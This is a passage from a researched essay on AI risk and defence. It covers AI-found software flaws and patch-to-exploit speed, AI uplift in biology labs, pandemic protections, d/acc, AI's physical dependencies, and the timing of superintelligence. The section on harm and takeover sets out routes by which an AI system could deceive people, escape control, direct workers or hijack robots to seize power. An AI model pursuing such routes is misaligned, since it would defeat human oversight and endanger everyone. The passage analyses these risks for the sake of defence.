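However, the backlog overstates the danger because Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without an independent check. The maintainers of curl, a widely used data transfer tool, had rejected 19 of 34 published reports, confirmed six as minor and not yet assessed the other nine, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5 percent of its findings as critical or high-severity, while maintainers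 gave only 51.3 percent those ratings.

VulnCheck, a company that sells data on security flaws, counts only 217 fixes. KIberblick explains that this figure covers entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger, while the 629 also includes repairs that maintainers released without replying to the bug report. VulnCheck also found that attackers are known to have used only 2 of the 442 published flaws that Anthropic is credited with finding. This is somewhat reassuring, but attacks can go unnoticed, and the unpublished flaws may be more useful to an attacker.

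The bottleneck has moved from finding software flaws to checking and repairing them. Anthropic calls human review the rate-limiting step and says it has confirmed more flaws than it has the capacity to report. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects. This saves maintainers a lot of work, but someone still has to check the raw findings.

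### The time between a patch and its installation

Publishing a patch can help attackers, because comparing the old and new code shows them where the flaw was. This comparison used to take experts weeks. In a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant, attackers took a month or more to exploit 16 of 25 such flaws.

*Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) tested how much AI shortens the time needed to turn a software patch into a working attack. Given 18 Firefox patches, the AI model Mythos Preview produced eight working attacks in about 12 hours, the first in under an hour. The repaired version of Firefox typically reached users 19 days after the fix became public. The model also produced eight attacks from 21 Windows patches, at an average cost of about $2,000 each. Microsoft's managed update service takes about a week to offer a patch to 90 percent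 of devices, and forces a restart only on day 11.

These tests covered one step of a real attack. The Firefox attacks worked against one component instead of the whole browser, and the Windows attacks assumed that the attacker could already run programs on the machine. But real attackers are getting faster too. Digital Today reports that attackers exploited a flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI agents, 20 hours after its disclosure, and a flaw in a program called Marimo less than 10 hours after its disclosure.

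Medical devices and industrial controllers are the hardest to protect. Many can be updated only during scheduled maintenance, and some depend on the manufacturer for every change. If a factory services its controllers once a year, a new patch takes six months on average to be installed. The WannaCry attack in 2017 disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts, even though Microsoft had released a patch 59 days earlier. If attackers needed hours instead of weeks to develop an attack, they would find many more of these machines unprotected.

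Defenders should do better with new software, because a developer who finds a flaw before release has no installed machines to update. Developers can also prevent whole classes of flaws. As Google's programmers moved to languages that prevent common memory errors, the share of Android's security flaws caused by these errors fell from 76 percent in 2019 to 24 percent in 2024. AI may therefore favour defenders once people have replaced old code and equipment, but it favours attackers until then.

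### Can AI help novices in a laboratory?

The best public evidence on AI and pandemic risk is a randomised trial from the summer of 2025, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In the trial, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to attempt tasks that model the work of producing a virus. Half could use leading AI models without some of their usual safeguards, while the others had only the internet.

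Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) finished the core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The AI group got further on average. In a statistical model that combines all the tasks, success on a typical task was an estimated 1.4 times as likely with AI, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource.

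Lack of manual skill explains only part of the failure. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reanalysed the participants' conversations and notebooks and found that the models had often given wrong advice. On one task, the original analysis implied that 56 people in the AI group had reached the hands-on stage with a sound plan and that 12 of them succeeded. The reanalysis found that only 29 had a workable plan, which raises the success rate at that stage from 21 to 41 percent. Models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes, but only a new trial could show how much difference that makes.

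Better advice would not remove every obstacle. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* asked forecasters what it would mean if a repeat of the trial found that AI made novices five times as successful. They associated that result with only a doubling in the chance of a human-caused outbreak.

### Attackers also have to do physical work

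Attackers need equipment, materials and practice, and they have to work in secret. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with plenty of money and some trained scientists, tried to use biological weapons in the early 1990s and is not known to have killed anyone with them. It then turned to nerve gas, which killed 13 people in the Tokyo subway in 1995. If physical work slows attackers as much as it slows defenders, faster information work does not necessarily leave the world exposed to attack.

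Automation could weaken the protection that comes from needing laboratory skill. Scientists in Shanghai have built a laboratory in which AI agents plan and run experiments from written requests. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, observes that such laboratories reduce the skill users need, but that people still had to build and supply this one and deal with some equipment failures. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that experts rely too much on inexperience as a safeguard, because some misuse would need only basic laboratory skills. People who already have such training are also likely to benefit from AI sooner than novices, and a trial of novices provides little evidence about them.

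Unlike most weapons, a pathogen also copies itself. An attacker's physical work ends once the disease begins to spread, while defenders may have to make and deliver billions of vaccine doses. The physical difficulty of an attack therefore limits how many people could carry one out, but does little to shorten the wait for protection afterwards.

### Protection against pandemics

Most of the wait for a Covid-19 vaccine came after it had been designed. Moderna shipped the first batch of its vaccine for human trials 42 days after settling on a genetic sequence, so faster design would have saved only a few weeks of the eleven months before authorisation. At the end of 2021, after a year of vaccination, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose.

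The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international fund for vaccine development, wants to have a vaccine ready for use within 100 days of identifying a new threat. That would require prototype vaccines for related viruses, factories on standby and trials planned in advance. In August 2025, by contrast, the United States health department cancelled about $500 million of messenger RNA vaccine projects.

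Even 100 days is long in a fast outbreak. If cases double every five days and nothing slows them, they multiply about a millionfold in that time. Detecting the outbreak 15 days sooner would let people respond when it was an eighth of the size. Many cities already test sewage for known diseases. Sequencing all the genetic material in a sample could also reveal an unknown one, and falling costs have made this more practical. *The UK announces a new AI biosecurity lab* (Lloyd, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the British government announced a laboratory meant to detect threats earlier, but the laboratory is too new to judge. Gavi's *AI‑designed viruses are a test of whether biosecurity can keep pace* lists another defence, used before any outbreak begins, in which companies that make DNA screen their orders.

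People can put respirators, air filters and germicidal light in place years before a pandemic because, unlike vaccines, these protections do not depend on knowing which pathogen is coming. In early 2020, however, the American national stockpile held about 12 million N95 respirators, masks that filter out at least 95 percent of fine particles, while officials estimated that a severe pandemic would require 3.5 billion in a year. Reusable respirators last for years and would make a stockpile much cheaper to maintain.

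The evidence for germicidal light is more mixed. Far-UVC lamps give off ultraviolet light that kills microbes in the air but barely penetrates human skin. In 2022 Ewan Eadie and colleagues found that these lamps cut live airborne bacteria in a room-sized chamber by 98 percent. Results in ordinary buildings may be much weaker. In a 2025 trial of another kind of ultraviolet unit in Australian care homes, Andrew Shoubridge and colleagues found no statistically significant fall in respiratory infections on their main measure. Far-UVC lamps also produce some ozone, so they need adequate ventilation.

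None of these measures has to stop every infection. If each infected person would normally infect R₀ others, and two measures independently prevent fractions a and b of those infections, then

new infections per case = R₀ × (1 − a) × (1 − b)

If each infected person would otherwise infect three others on average (an R₀ of 3), cleaner air that prevents 40 percent of infections and masks that prevent half of the rest reduce that number to 0.9, and the outbreak shrinks because the number is below 1.

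### Differential technological development

Installing protections early is one form of *differential technological development*, a term the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced in 2002. It means speeding up *protective technologies* relative to dangerous ones. Protective technologies are those that mainly prevent, detect or limit harm. For biotechnology, Bostrom recommended promoting vaccines, protective gear and sensors while delaying biological weapons for as long as possible. The aim is to increase the defender's head start in the formula above.

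In *Differential technology development* (2022), Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues turned the idea into advice for governments, charities and companies that fund research. The protective technologies they cover include those that make a dangerous product safer (seat belts), defend against it (vaccines) or replace it (solar panels).

*Differential technological development* argues that the order in which technologies arrive can change, even if every possible and useful technology will eventually be invented. The order matters because a dangerous pathogen, for example, would do far less harm if buildings already had clean indoor air.

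### Defensive accelerationism

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed a version of this idea in 2023 called defensive accelerationism, or d/acc. Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, explains that the "d" also stands for "decentralised" and "democratic". He divides defence into four areas, two physical and two digital. The last column of the table gives an assessment of what slows each area.

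| Area | Examples | Slowest step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Physical, large-scale | Local solar power and batteries that keep working when the grid fails | Installation |
| Physical, biological | Air filtering, vaccines, disease monitoring | Manufacturing, trials, installation |
| Digital, computer security | Secure software, proofs of identity that reveal no personal details | Checking and updating |
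| Digital, information | Notes that users add to misleading posts, prediction markets | Adoption |

Bostrom's 2002 paper lists surveillance among technologies that reduce risk. Buterin distrusts protection that depends on a powerful central authority, because that authority may be the source of the danger. He cites the World Health Organization's slowness to accept that Covid-19 spreads through the air. His approach works better for air filters, which any building owner can install, than for DNA screening, which fails if some suppliers refuse to take part.

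Digital protections have advanced faster than biological ones. In early 2025, Buterin cited identity proofs that governments were already using and a very successful year for prediction markets, while his biological examples were mostly research projects and growing interest in clean air. AI could widen this gap because it speeds up writing secure software more than installing air filters.

Funders have begun to support defensive technology. Entrepreneur First, a company that helps people found start-ups, created a programme for it after Buterin's essay, according to 80,000 Hours. In 2025 Valthos, which makes software to identify biological threats, raised $30 million from investors including OpenAI and Peter Thiel's Founders Fund. The same year, the OpenAI Foundation said it would eventually spend $25 billion on health and on making society more resilient to AI. These plans and early investments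 are better evidence of interest in protection than of how much protection exists.

One criticism Buterin found especially compelling is that there isn't time to build all these defences if superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than any human) may be only a few years away. He accepts that society might then also need to slow the danger, for instance with legal liability or, in an emergency, by temporarily cutting the world's computing power.

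### Deciding what counts as protective

Many technologies can both protect people and endanger them. In *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, the physicist Nielsen (2024) gives the example of a seemingly defensive missile shield, which may make a country more willing to strike first because it no longer fears retaliation. Similarly, the skills that let Mythos Preview help maintainers find flaws also let it write attacks. Bostrom's original paper counted superintelligence as worth promoting because it could reduce other risks, though Nielsen suspects few people would accept that classification today.

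Effects are also hard to predict. Refrigerator makers replaced ammonia, which is poisonous, with chlorofluorocarbons, which were much safer for people in the kitchen. Decades later, scientists discovered that these chemicals were destroying the ozone layer. In 1930, the switch would have looked like a clear case of a safer technology replacing a dangerous one.

These objections are strongest against forecasts about unfamiliar technologies. Air filters seem unlikely to help anyone start a pandemic, and Nielsen accepts that fire-resistant building materials and safer aircraft clearly reduce risk. Sandbrink and colleagues find that the approach can still be useful late in a harmful technology's spread, when the technology's effects are easier to see. Nielsen also recommends that funders reassess projects as evidence comes in.

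Nielsen's objection about markets is harder to answer, because it applies even when everyone agrees that a technology is protective. Companies make products safer when the danger is obvious and falls on their customers. After early Comet jet airliners crashed in the 1950s, rival manufacturers quickly learned to build safer ones. But customers spend too little on protection when most of the benefit goes to others. Suppose an air cleaner costs $1,000 and prevents $400 of illness for the restaurant that buys it and $2,000 for everyone else. The restaurant won't buy it, although society would gain a net $1,400.

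Governments can correct this by paying for protection themselves. Large early orders may also make products such as germicidal lamps cheaper later, if their prices follow an experience curve. Buterin also suggests making the owners of computers and laboratories partly liable if an AI system takes over their equipment and causes a catastrophe. That would give them a reason to pay for security that mainly protects other people.

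Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, uses the phrase "recipes for ruin" for cheap, simple methods that would let a small group cause a catastrophe. Nobody knows of one today, but he thinks people will probably discover some eventually, and that AI would make this happen sooner. If no defence worked against a recipe, subsidising defences would not help, and the only protection would be to avoid the research that leads to it.

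## How far AI depends on factories, energy and human labour

The slow physical work that delays vaccines and air filters also limits AI. People make the chips that AI systems run on, replace them when they wear out, and power and repair the buildings that house them. Some researchers think this dependence makes AI safer. They argue that an AI system that killed everyone would lose the people who keep it running, and that to operate without them it would first have to build mines, factories and power plants. That would take years and be hard to hide, so governments would have time to respond.

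The research group AI Impacts argues that the electricity grid would soon fail without crews and spare parts. It was replying to a scenario by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, in which everyone on Earth falls dead within the same second. AI chips last about five to seven years, and much of the knowledge needed to make new ones exists only in the heads of engineers at a few companies. An AI system might learn these skills, but it would have to practise them to be sure it had mastered them. People would notice a system making its own chips far more easily than one lying about its goals.

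This reasoning applies only to AI systems that care about the long term. AI Impacts replies that a system without long-term goals would have less reason to seize power, but accepts that such a system could still destroy itself and everyone else, as some murderers do on a smaller scale.

### From chip factory to data centre

The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. In a step called advanced packaging, it bonds each processor to stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which supply data fast enough to keep the processor busy. The finished chips go to a data centre, which needs electrical transformers and either a grid connection or its own power plant.

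| Part of the chain | Lead time | How companies work around it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New chip factory | 2–3 years | Reserve capacity at existing factories |
| High-end memory | 1–2 years | Sign long contracts with memory makers |
| Data centre building | 4 months to 3 years | Convert existing factories |
| Large transformers | 2–3 years | Order before choosing a site |
| Gas turbines | About 5 years | Use smaller engines, fuel cells and batteries |

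The lead times for memory, transformers and turbines are International Energy Agency (IEA) figures that *The IEA Weighs in* reports. The one for chip factories comes from TSMC's chief executive, as quoted by the podcast SuperDataScience. Developers order most of these things at the same time, so the delays overlap:

time until a data centre runs = longest of (chips, building, power)

If the chips take 18 months, the building two years and the power supply five, getting the chips sooner saves no time at all.

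The bottleneck has moved several times. Epoch AI finds that packaging held back AI chips in late 2024 and memory did so through 2025. In June 2026 both were still getting scarcer, according to eWeek's *AI Chip Bottlenecks Put Enterprise Plans Under Pressure* (2026). *AI data center boom hits a human bottleneck* (Killian, 2026) described a shortage of skilled construction workers. By October, the limits in the United States extended beyond chips to the grid, construction speed, immature technology and funding, as reported in *AI infrastructure faces four hurdles* (Liu, 2026). Memory probably now limits how many AI chips the world can make, and power limits how quickly American companies can switch them on. The memory shortage should last until at least the end of 2027, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*.

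Many American developers plan to avoid the queue for grid connections by generating their own power. Kauf (2026), in *Key questions on energy and AI*, counts 47 gigawatts of planned gas plants at American data centres. The IEA found from satellite images that only about a fifth of these projects had begun clearing land or building. It also calculates that on-site gas plants must have 30 to 70 percent more capacity than the data centre needs, because AI computing causes sudden swings in demand and the supply must never fail. This extra capacity would require more turbines, which are already scarce.

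### How much electricity AI uses

Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, and the IEA expects them to use 950 in 2030, about 3 percent of the world's demand. Consumption by data centres that focus on AI grew by 50 percent in 2025. The IEA expects it to triple by 2030, or grow about 25 percent a year, half the 2025 rate.

The energy needed for a given AI task has been falling at least tenfold a year. Total consumption still rises because more people use AI, and because writing software or making a video can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a short text answer.

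AI companies seem to be planning for more growth than the IEA forecasts. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI expects its data centre capacity to grow from 1.9 gigawatts in 2025 to "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts running constantly, OpenAI alone would account for almost half the growth in data centre demand that the IEA's figures imply for an average two-year period. Either the IEA's forecast is too low or some companies will miss their targets.

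### Better software on the same chips

AI can keep improving during a chip shortage because developers can find ways to get more from the chips they have. At recent rates, algorithms become three times as efficient each year and training compute grows fivefold, so effective compute grows 15-fold. If computing power stopped growing but algorithms kept improving at this rate, the same hardware would be 27 times as effective after three years. On a logarithmic scale, effective compute would grow at about 40 percent of its present pace.

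This is probably too optimistic, because finding better algorithms also takes computing power. But Davidson and colleagues estimate, with wide uncertainty, that software could become about a trillion times as efficient before it reached physical limits. They estimate that better chip technology could add a million-fold gain, and making more chips with energy available on Earth a hundred-thousand-fold gain.

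AI's dependence on factories therefore limits how many copies can run, and for how long, more than it limits how capable they can become. A government that monitored only the construction of new data centres could miss a large increase in the capability of AI running in existing ones.

### How many people AI needs

In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, METR researcher Ajeya Cotra defines a *self-sufficient* AI population as one that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human died. The definition includes the chips, power plants and robots that the AI systems would need. She thinks such a population might exist within five years and more likely than not will exist within ten.

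The journalist Timothy B. Lee disagrees with Cotra in their debate, *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*. He gives AI less than a 10 percent chance of no longer needing humans within 20 years, and his median estimate is 50 years. He bases this partly on reporting about a company whose small wheeled robots deliver lunches at an American university. The robots already worked well six years ago but have not spread everywhere, and he suspects that repairs and low profits are part of the reason. A humanoid robot that goes back to the factory each week with a worn-out elbow motor would have the same problem.

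Cotra guesses that AI now relies on tens of millions of people. If the number is 50 million, AI would still need 500,000 people after robots took over 99 percent of the work. Those people could not all live in one place, because some jobs have to be done on site, such as at a mine in Chile or a telephone pole. At 99.99 percent, the number falls to 5,000. Lee points out that Waymo's cars could handle about 99 percent of situations ten years ago, and that it proved very hard to predict how long the rest would take.

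They also disagree about chip factories, where workers set and fix particular machines using knowledge that isn't in any textbook. Lee thinks that if every employee in the industry vanished, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production. Cotra replies that companies have a strong financial reason to train AI on this knowledge, and that a capable system could work out the rest by trial and error. She may be right about the most profitable factories, but the incentive is weaker for the many small suppliers those factories depend on.

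AI systems that can direct workers may not need to replace them. Cotra describes people wearing head-mounted cameras and earpieces through which an AI system tells them what to do. Lee agrees that a society could technically run this way a decade or more before robots can do everything, although he hopes people would refuse. An AI system with money could also pay people to work. Power plant workers already work for wages, and they would not need to know who ultimately controlled the company.

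### Harm and takeover without self-sufficiency

Michael Vermeer of the research organisation RAND argues in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that human extinction is harder to bring about than many people assume. Even a disease that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave about 800,000 alive. According to RAND's 2025 report on the subject, as summarised by The Sociable, an AI system would need to aim for extinction, gain access to important physical systems, survive without human maintainers, and persuade or deceive people so that they helped it and failed to notice what it was doing.

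Other catastrophes depend much less on AI surviving without human maintainers. A person who uses AI to start a pandemic doesn't need the data centres to keep running afterwards, and neither does an AI system with no interest in its own future. In a reply to RAND, the Existential Risk Observatory argues that an AI system already in control could make some people build weapons or attack others, and would have no reason to hurry. It could keep the people it needed until robots replaced them.

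This reply explains how an AI system might keep power, but largely assumes that the system already has it. Davidson and Hadshar, writing for Forethought, note that many routes to a takeover depend on new physical infrastructure, such as automated factories or weapons under AI control. All else equal, the faster such infrastructure grows, the sooner AI could overthrow humanity. They expect industry to speed up later than software. Developers can run millions of copies of a new AI system as soon as it is trained, whereas building millions of copies of a perfect robot would take years.

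Slow physical progress therefore delays some routes to AI takeover but leaves others open. An AI system that needs its own drone factories has to wait for them to be built, and satellite images like those the IEA uses to follow data centres could reveal the construction. But a system that works through existing weapons, companies or officials needs to build very little. The delay also helps only if governments act during it, and they may be unwilling to shut down data centres once hospitals, banks and armies depend on them.

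### Which companies and countries gain power

Davidson and colleagues argue that who holds power depends on which part of AI development speeds up. They describe three feedback loops, in which AI improves software, designs better chips, or builds more chips.

| What AI speeds up | Main delay | Who controls progress |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Software | About 3 months to train a leading model | Owners of existing chips and the best algorithms, mostly in the United States |
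| Software and chip technology | Many months to produce new chips | Also suppliers in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands |
| Software, chip technology and chip production | Years to build factories | Also countries with strong industry, such as China, or a willingness to build quickly, such as the Gulf states |

If AI can keep advancing rapidly through software alone, one company could pull far ahead of the rest, and its leaders might use AI to stage a coup. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle already held 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. If progress needs new factories, more companies and governments would have something to bargain with, and the time it takes to build those factories would help prevent any one company from gaining too much power.

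It could also shift power towards China, which has far more industry than the United States.

| Measure | United States | China |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Electricity used, 2025 | About 4,200 terawatt-hours | About 10,400 terawatt-hours |
| Industrial robots installed, 2024 | About 34,000 | About 295,000 |
| Steel produced, 2024 | About 80 million tonnes | About 1 billion tonnes |
| Share of world manufacturing output | About 17% | About 28% |

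Many of the leading makers of humanoid robots are Chinese too, according to *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025). China is weaker in chipmaking because export controls prevent the Dutch company ASML from selling it the machines that print the most advanced chips.

In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss whether authoritarian countries could build an automated industry first even if they lose the race to human-level AI. Such governments can often override local objections and keep consumption low so that more output goes into new factories. But democracies have also expanded production quickly when they felt threatened. American factories built fewer than 13,000 aircraft in 1940 and about 96,000 in 1944.

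The value of starting first depends on how fast an automated economy grows:

leader's output / follower's output = 2^(head start / doubling time)

Binder calculates that if output doubles every year, a two-year head start gives the leader four times the follower's production. If people consume part of the output and doubling takes 2.2 years, the leader produces only 1.9 times as much. In 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*, the possible gaps run from tenfold to a thousandfold. With yearly doubling, a tenfold gap needs a head start of 3.3 years and a thousandfold gap needs ten, unless rivals grow much more slowly.

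Automation could change the balance of power within countries as well. Binder argues that governments listen to citizens partly because they need them as taxpayers and soldiers, and that a government with automated factories and weapons would no longer need them in either role. He compares such a country to a state that lives on oil revenue and can ignore its people. Norway shows that oil wealth doesn't have to end democracy, but it was already a democracy when it found oil. If full automation takes decades, countries will have more time to write laws that protect citizens' power before governments stop needing their work.

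### Whether delay stores up a sudden change

A long physical delay might end abruptly. In Davidson and colleagues' "bumpy" scenario, software improves about a thousandfold in a burst and then slows. Progress speeds up again later as AI improves chips and builds factories. In their "rapid" scenario, software improves at least a millionfold within months. AI then becomes good enough at engineering to shorten the delays in making chips, so industry starts growing rapidly before the software gains have visibly slowed.

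Robots could produce a jump of their own if manufacturers build large numbers of them before the software is good enough to make them useful:

effective robot workforce = number of robots × share of a worker's tasks each can do

Suppose the world has 10 million robots and each can do 5 percent of a worker's tasks. Together they can do the work of 500,000 people. If new software raises the share to 50 percent, they can do the work of 5 million as soon as their owners install it. With only 100,000 robots, the same update would raise the total from 5,000 workers to 50,000, and further growth would depend on factories building more robots.

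Vermeer and colleagues warn that a single software update could make millions of robots act for an enemy, whether a hostile state or an AI system that had escaped control. They recommend favouring specialised robots to limit the damage. For example, a hijacked welding arm bolted to a factory floor can do much less harm than a humanoid that can walk out of the building.

If software is the main thing holding robots back, better software could make existing robots much more useful. Cotra thinks it is, in which case every robot built today adds to a later jump in what robots can do. Lee thinks that robots' hands, batteries and durability are also far from good enough, so new software would not make today's robots much more useful. He expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a good prototype to 100 million or more affordable robots. There are still few humanoid robots, and the research firm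 Omdia estimated that manufacturers shipped about 13,000 in 2025. Factories already have nearly 5 million industrial robots, but most of them cannot move around.

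## Which technologies should come first, and how fast

Speeding up AI could end some dangers sooner and create others, so the right speed depends partly on how dangerous the world already is. *State risk* accumulates as long as the world stays in a given condition. The risk of nuclear war, for example, accumulates as long as countries keep nuclear weapons. *Transition risk* comes from passing through a change, such as the arrival of superintelligent AI. The distinction appears to be Nick Bostrom's, according to *State vs. step risk*. Waiting longer always adds state risk, but it may lower transition risk if people use the time to prepare.

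Suppose the yearly chance of an *existential catastrophe*, meaning human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects, is 0.1 percent until superintelligent AI arrives and removes it:

risk over n years = 1 − 0.999^n

That comes to 9.5 percent over 100 years and 4.9 percent over 50. Halving the wait therefore improves the chance of survival as long as the added transition risk is below about 4.9 percent. At that level, the chance of survival is 0.951 × 0.951, or 90.5 percent, the same as after waiting the full century.

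This argument depends almost entirely on dangers that people create. Andrew Snyder-Beattie and colleagues estimated in 2019 that natural disasters have less than a 1 in 870,000 chance of ending humanity each year. If natural disasters were the only danger, saving 50 years would justify adding less than a 0.006 percent risk of extinction.

Damon Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) weighs the two kinds of risk against each other. The best time to launch is when another year of safety work would improve the odds by only as much as another year of waiting worsens them. If transition risk, p, falls at a steady rate r each year and the state risk is δ, that moment comes when

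p / (1 − p) = δ / r

The table shows the best wait when transition risk starts at 20 percent.

| Yearly state risk | Safety improves 5% a year | Safety improves 20% a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01% | 92 years | 30 years |
| 0.1% | 46 years | 18 years |
| 1% | 4 years | 7 years |

If the state risk is 0.1 percent and safety progresses at the slower rate, society would launch at a transition risk of about 2 percent. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be "a rational gamble for humanity". He warned that selfish people who want to live to see the benefits would gamble more.

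### Superintelligence before other dangerous technologies

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom argued that superintelligence should arrive before other dangerous technologies, such as advanced nanotechnology. Superintelligence could help prevent a nanotechnology disaster, but nanotechnology would do little to make AI safe. Suppose nanotechnology carries a 10 percent risk and superintelligence 20 percent. If nanotechnology comes first, humanity faces both risks, for a total of 1 − 0.9 × 0.8, or 28 percent. If superintelligence comes first and then keeps nanotechnology safe, the total is 20 percent.

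According to *Superintelligence 27*, a reading guide to his book, Bostrom thought fast progress in computer hardware was broadly undesirable because he judged the state risk before AI to be low compared with AI's transition risk. He also expected a race between developers to reduce spending on safety. Pollock's notes on *Superintelligence* quote him as writing that a united and careful world "could afford to go slow".

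The reading guide reports an objection based on the "Great Filter", the idea that something stops most life in the universe from spreading visibly through space. An AI system that destroyed its makers might well spread visibly itself, so the fact that we see no such spread could be a sign that other dangers are worse than Bostrom thought. This is weak evidence, because the filter may lie in our past, for example if life hardly ever begins.

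Uneven progress has already produced part of the order Bostrom wanted, with AI well ahead of nanotechnology. His argument fits engineered pathogens less well, because AI could help people make them long before any AI system is capable enough to protect the world from them.

### The cost of waiting for people alive now

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, returned to the question from the standpoint of people who already exist. About 170,000 of them die every day. He compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that is otherwise fatal. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. An immediate launch that kills everyone with probability x therefore lengthens the average life if

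(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any x below 97 percent. If AI added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33 percent. The startling figure comes almost entirely from assuming that AI would defeat ageing, in a field where it has so far saved a year or two per drug.

Bostrom's fuller models account for safety research and for people's reluctance to risk their lives. Few would accept a coin toss that would either double their remaining years or kill them at once. In many of these models, the best plan is to reach human-level AI quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment, because safety research should progress fastest once researchers have the actual system to study.

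The paper also connects the timing of AI to progress in medicine. If people became confident that therapies would cut age-related decline by 90 percent within five years, they could wait 50 years for safer AI with less risk of dying than they now face in waiting ten. Bostrom's case for launching AI early is therefore stronger when medical progress is slow.

Bostrom's models probably overstate the harm of a short delay. They give everyone the same 2.5 percent chance of dying each year, but the actual death rate of 170,000 people a day is only about 0.75 percent of the world's population a year. If we replace extinction with ordinary deaths in Binder's formula, and assume that transition risk starts at 20 percent and falls 20 percent a year, the best wait is about three years at Bostrom's death rate and eight or nine at the actual one.

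Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, also favours acceleration mainly for its benefits to people alive today. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, finds that position "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Bostrom does not offer his conclusion as the best policy all things considered. In the version posted as *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he writes that he did not address which timing would minimise existential risk and left that for future work, which "might never get done".

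### Improving people and institutions first

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want the opposite order. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they call for a global ban on advanced AI. Bostrom notes that they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, and have suggested first creating a team of genetically engineered geniuses to guide the world through it. In October 2025, signatories of a statement organised by the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be made safe. Under Vitalik Buterin's programme, defences such as clean indoor air would come first.

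Developing human enhancement before AI can also lower the total risk. Suppose enhancement takes 25 years and carries a 2 percent risk of its own, but halves AI's transition risk from 20 to 10 percent. With a state risk of 0.1 percent a year, the total risk is 1 − 0.98 × 0.9 × 0.999^25, or about 14 percent, compared with 20 percent for developing AI immediately. With a state risk of 1 percent a year, waiting raises the total to about 31 percent.

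Human enhancement has not come far. Parents who use IVF can choose between embryos by genetic score. Ehud Karavani and colleagues estimated in 2019 that choosing the highest-scoring embryo would add about 2.5 IQ points on average. In 2024 *The Guardian* reported that the start-up Heliospect claimed a gain of more than six points. The only well-documented births of gene-edited children followed He Jiankui's experiments in China, announced in 2018. He Jiankui was trying to make the children resistant to HIV, and he was sent to prison for the experiments. Brain implants have let paralysed people control computers, but they don't make anyone more intelligent.

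Time is a bigger obstacle than the size of these effects. A child born in 2027 from a selected embryo will turn 20 in 2047, so this kind of enhancement takes a generation to show results. It could help with superintelligence only if governments held AI back for decades.

Enhancement could also backfire. *TheCentralArgument Map*, a diagram of the arguments in Bostrom's book, includes the worry that enhancement is a route to superintelligence. Cleverer researchers would speed up AI as well as AI safety. The map also includes an argument against any long delay, which is that society will prepare seriously for superintelligence only once work on it is under way. Air filters and better disease monitoring avoid most of these problems, because people can put them in place within years and they don't help anyone build AI.

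### Does faster growth make the world safer?

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, ask how fast technology as a whole should advance. Philip Trammell is an economist at Stanford, and Leopold Aschenbrenner is a former OpenAI researcher who now runs an investment fund. Much earlier research assumed that a world without new technology would be perfectly safe, but Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that some dangerous technology already exists.

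In the simplest form of their model, the yearly risk depends only on the level of technology the world has reached:

total risk = sum over all levels of (yearly risk at that level × years spent there)

The chance of survival is e^(−total risk), where total risk is the yearly risk added up over time. Doubling the speed of progress halves the time spent at each level of technology, which halves the total risk. A permanent halt is the worst choice in the long run. If technology stops at a level where the yearly risk is 0.1 percent, the chance of catastrophe reaches 50 percent within about 700 years, and catastrophe eventually becomes certain. If the yearly risk never falls towards zero as technology advances, catastrophe is also certain at ordinary rates of growth, so going faster can't make the final outcome worse.

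This gives no reason to expect safety in the future. Trammell and Aschenbrenner describe two ways growth could make us safer. It speeds up technological solutions, such as vaccines, and it makes people richer and more willing to pay for safety. The second effect could produce an "existential risk Kuznets curve", in which risk first rises and then falls, as some kinds of pollution have in countries that grew rich.

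Their December 2024 draft sets out the mathematics. Society consumes a share x of what its technology, A, would allow, and gives up the rest for safety:

yearly risk = constant × A^α × x^β

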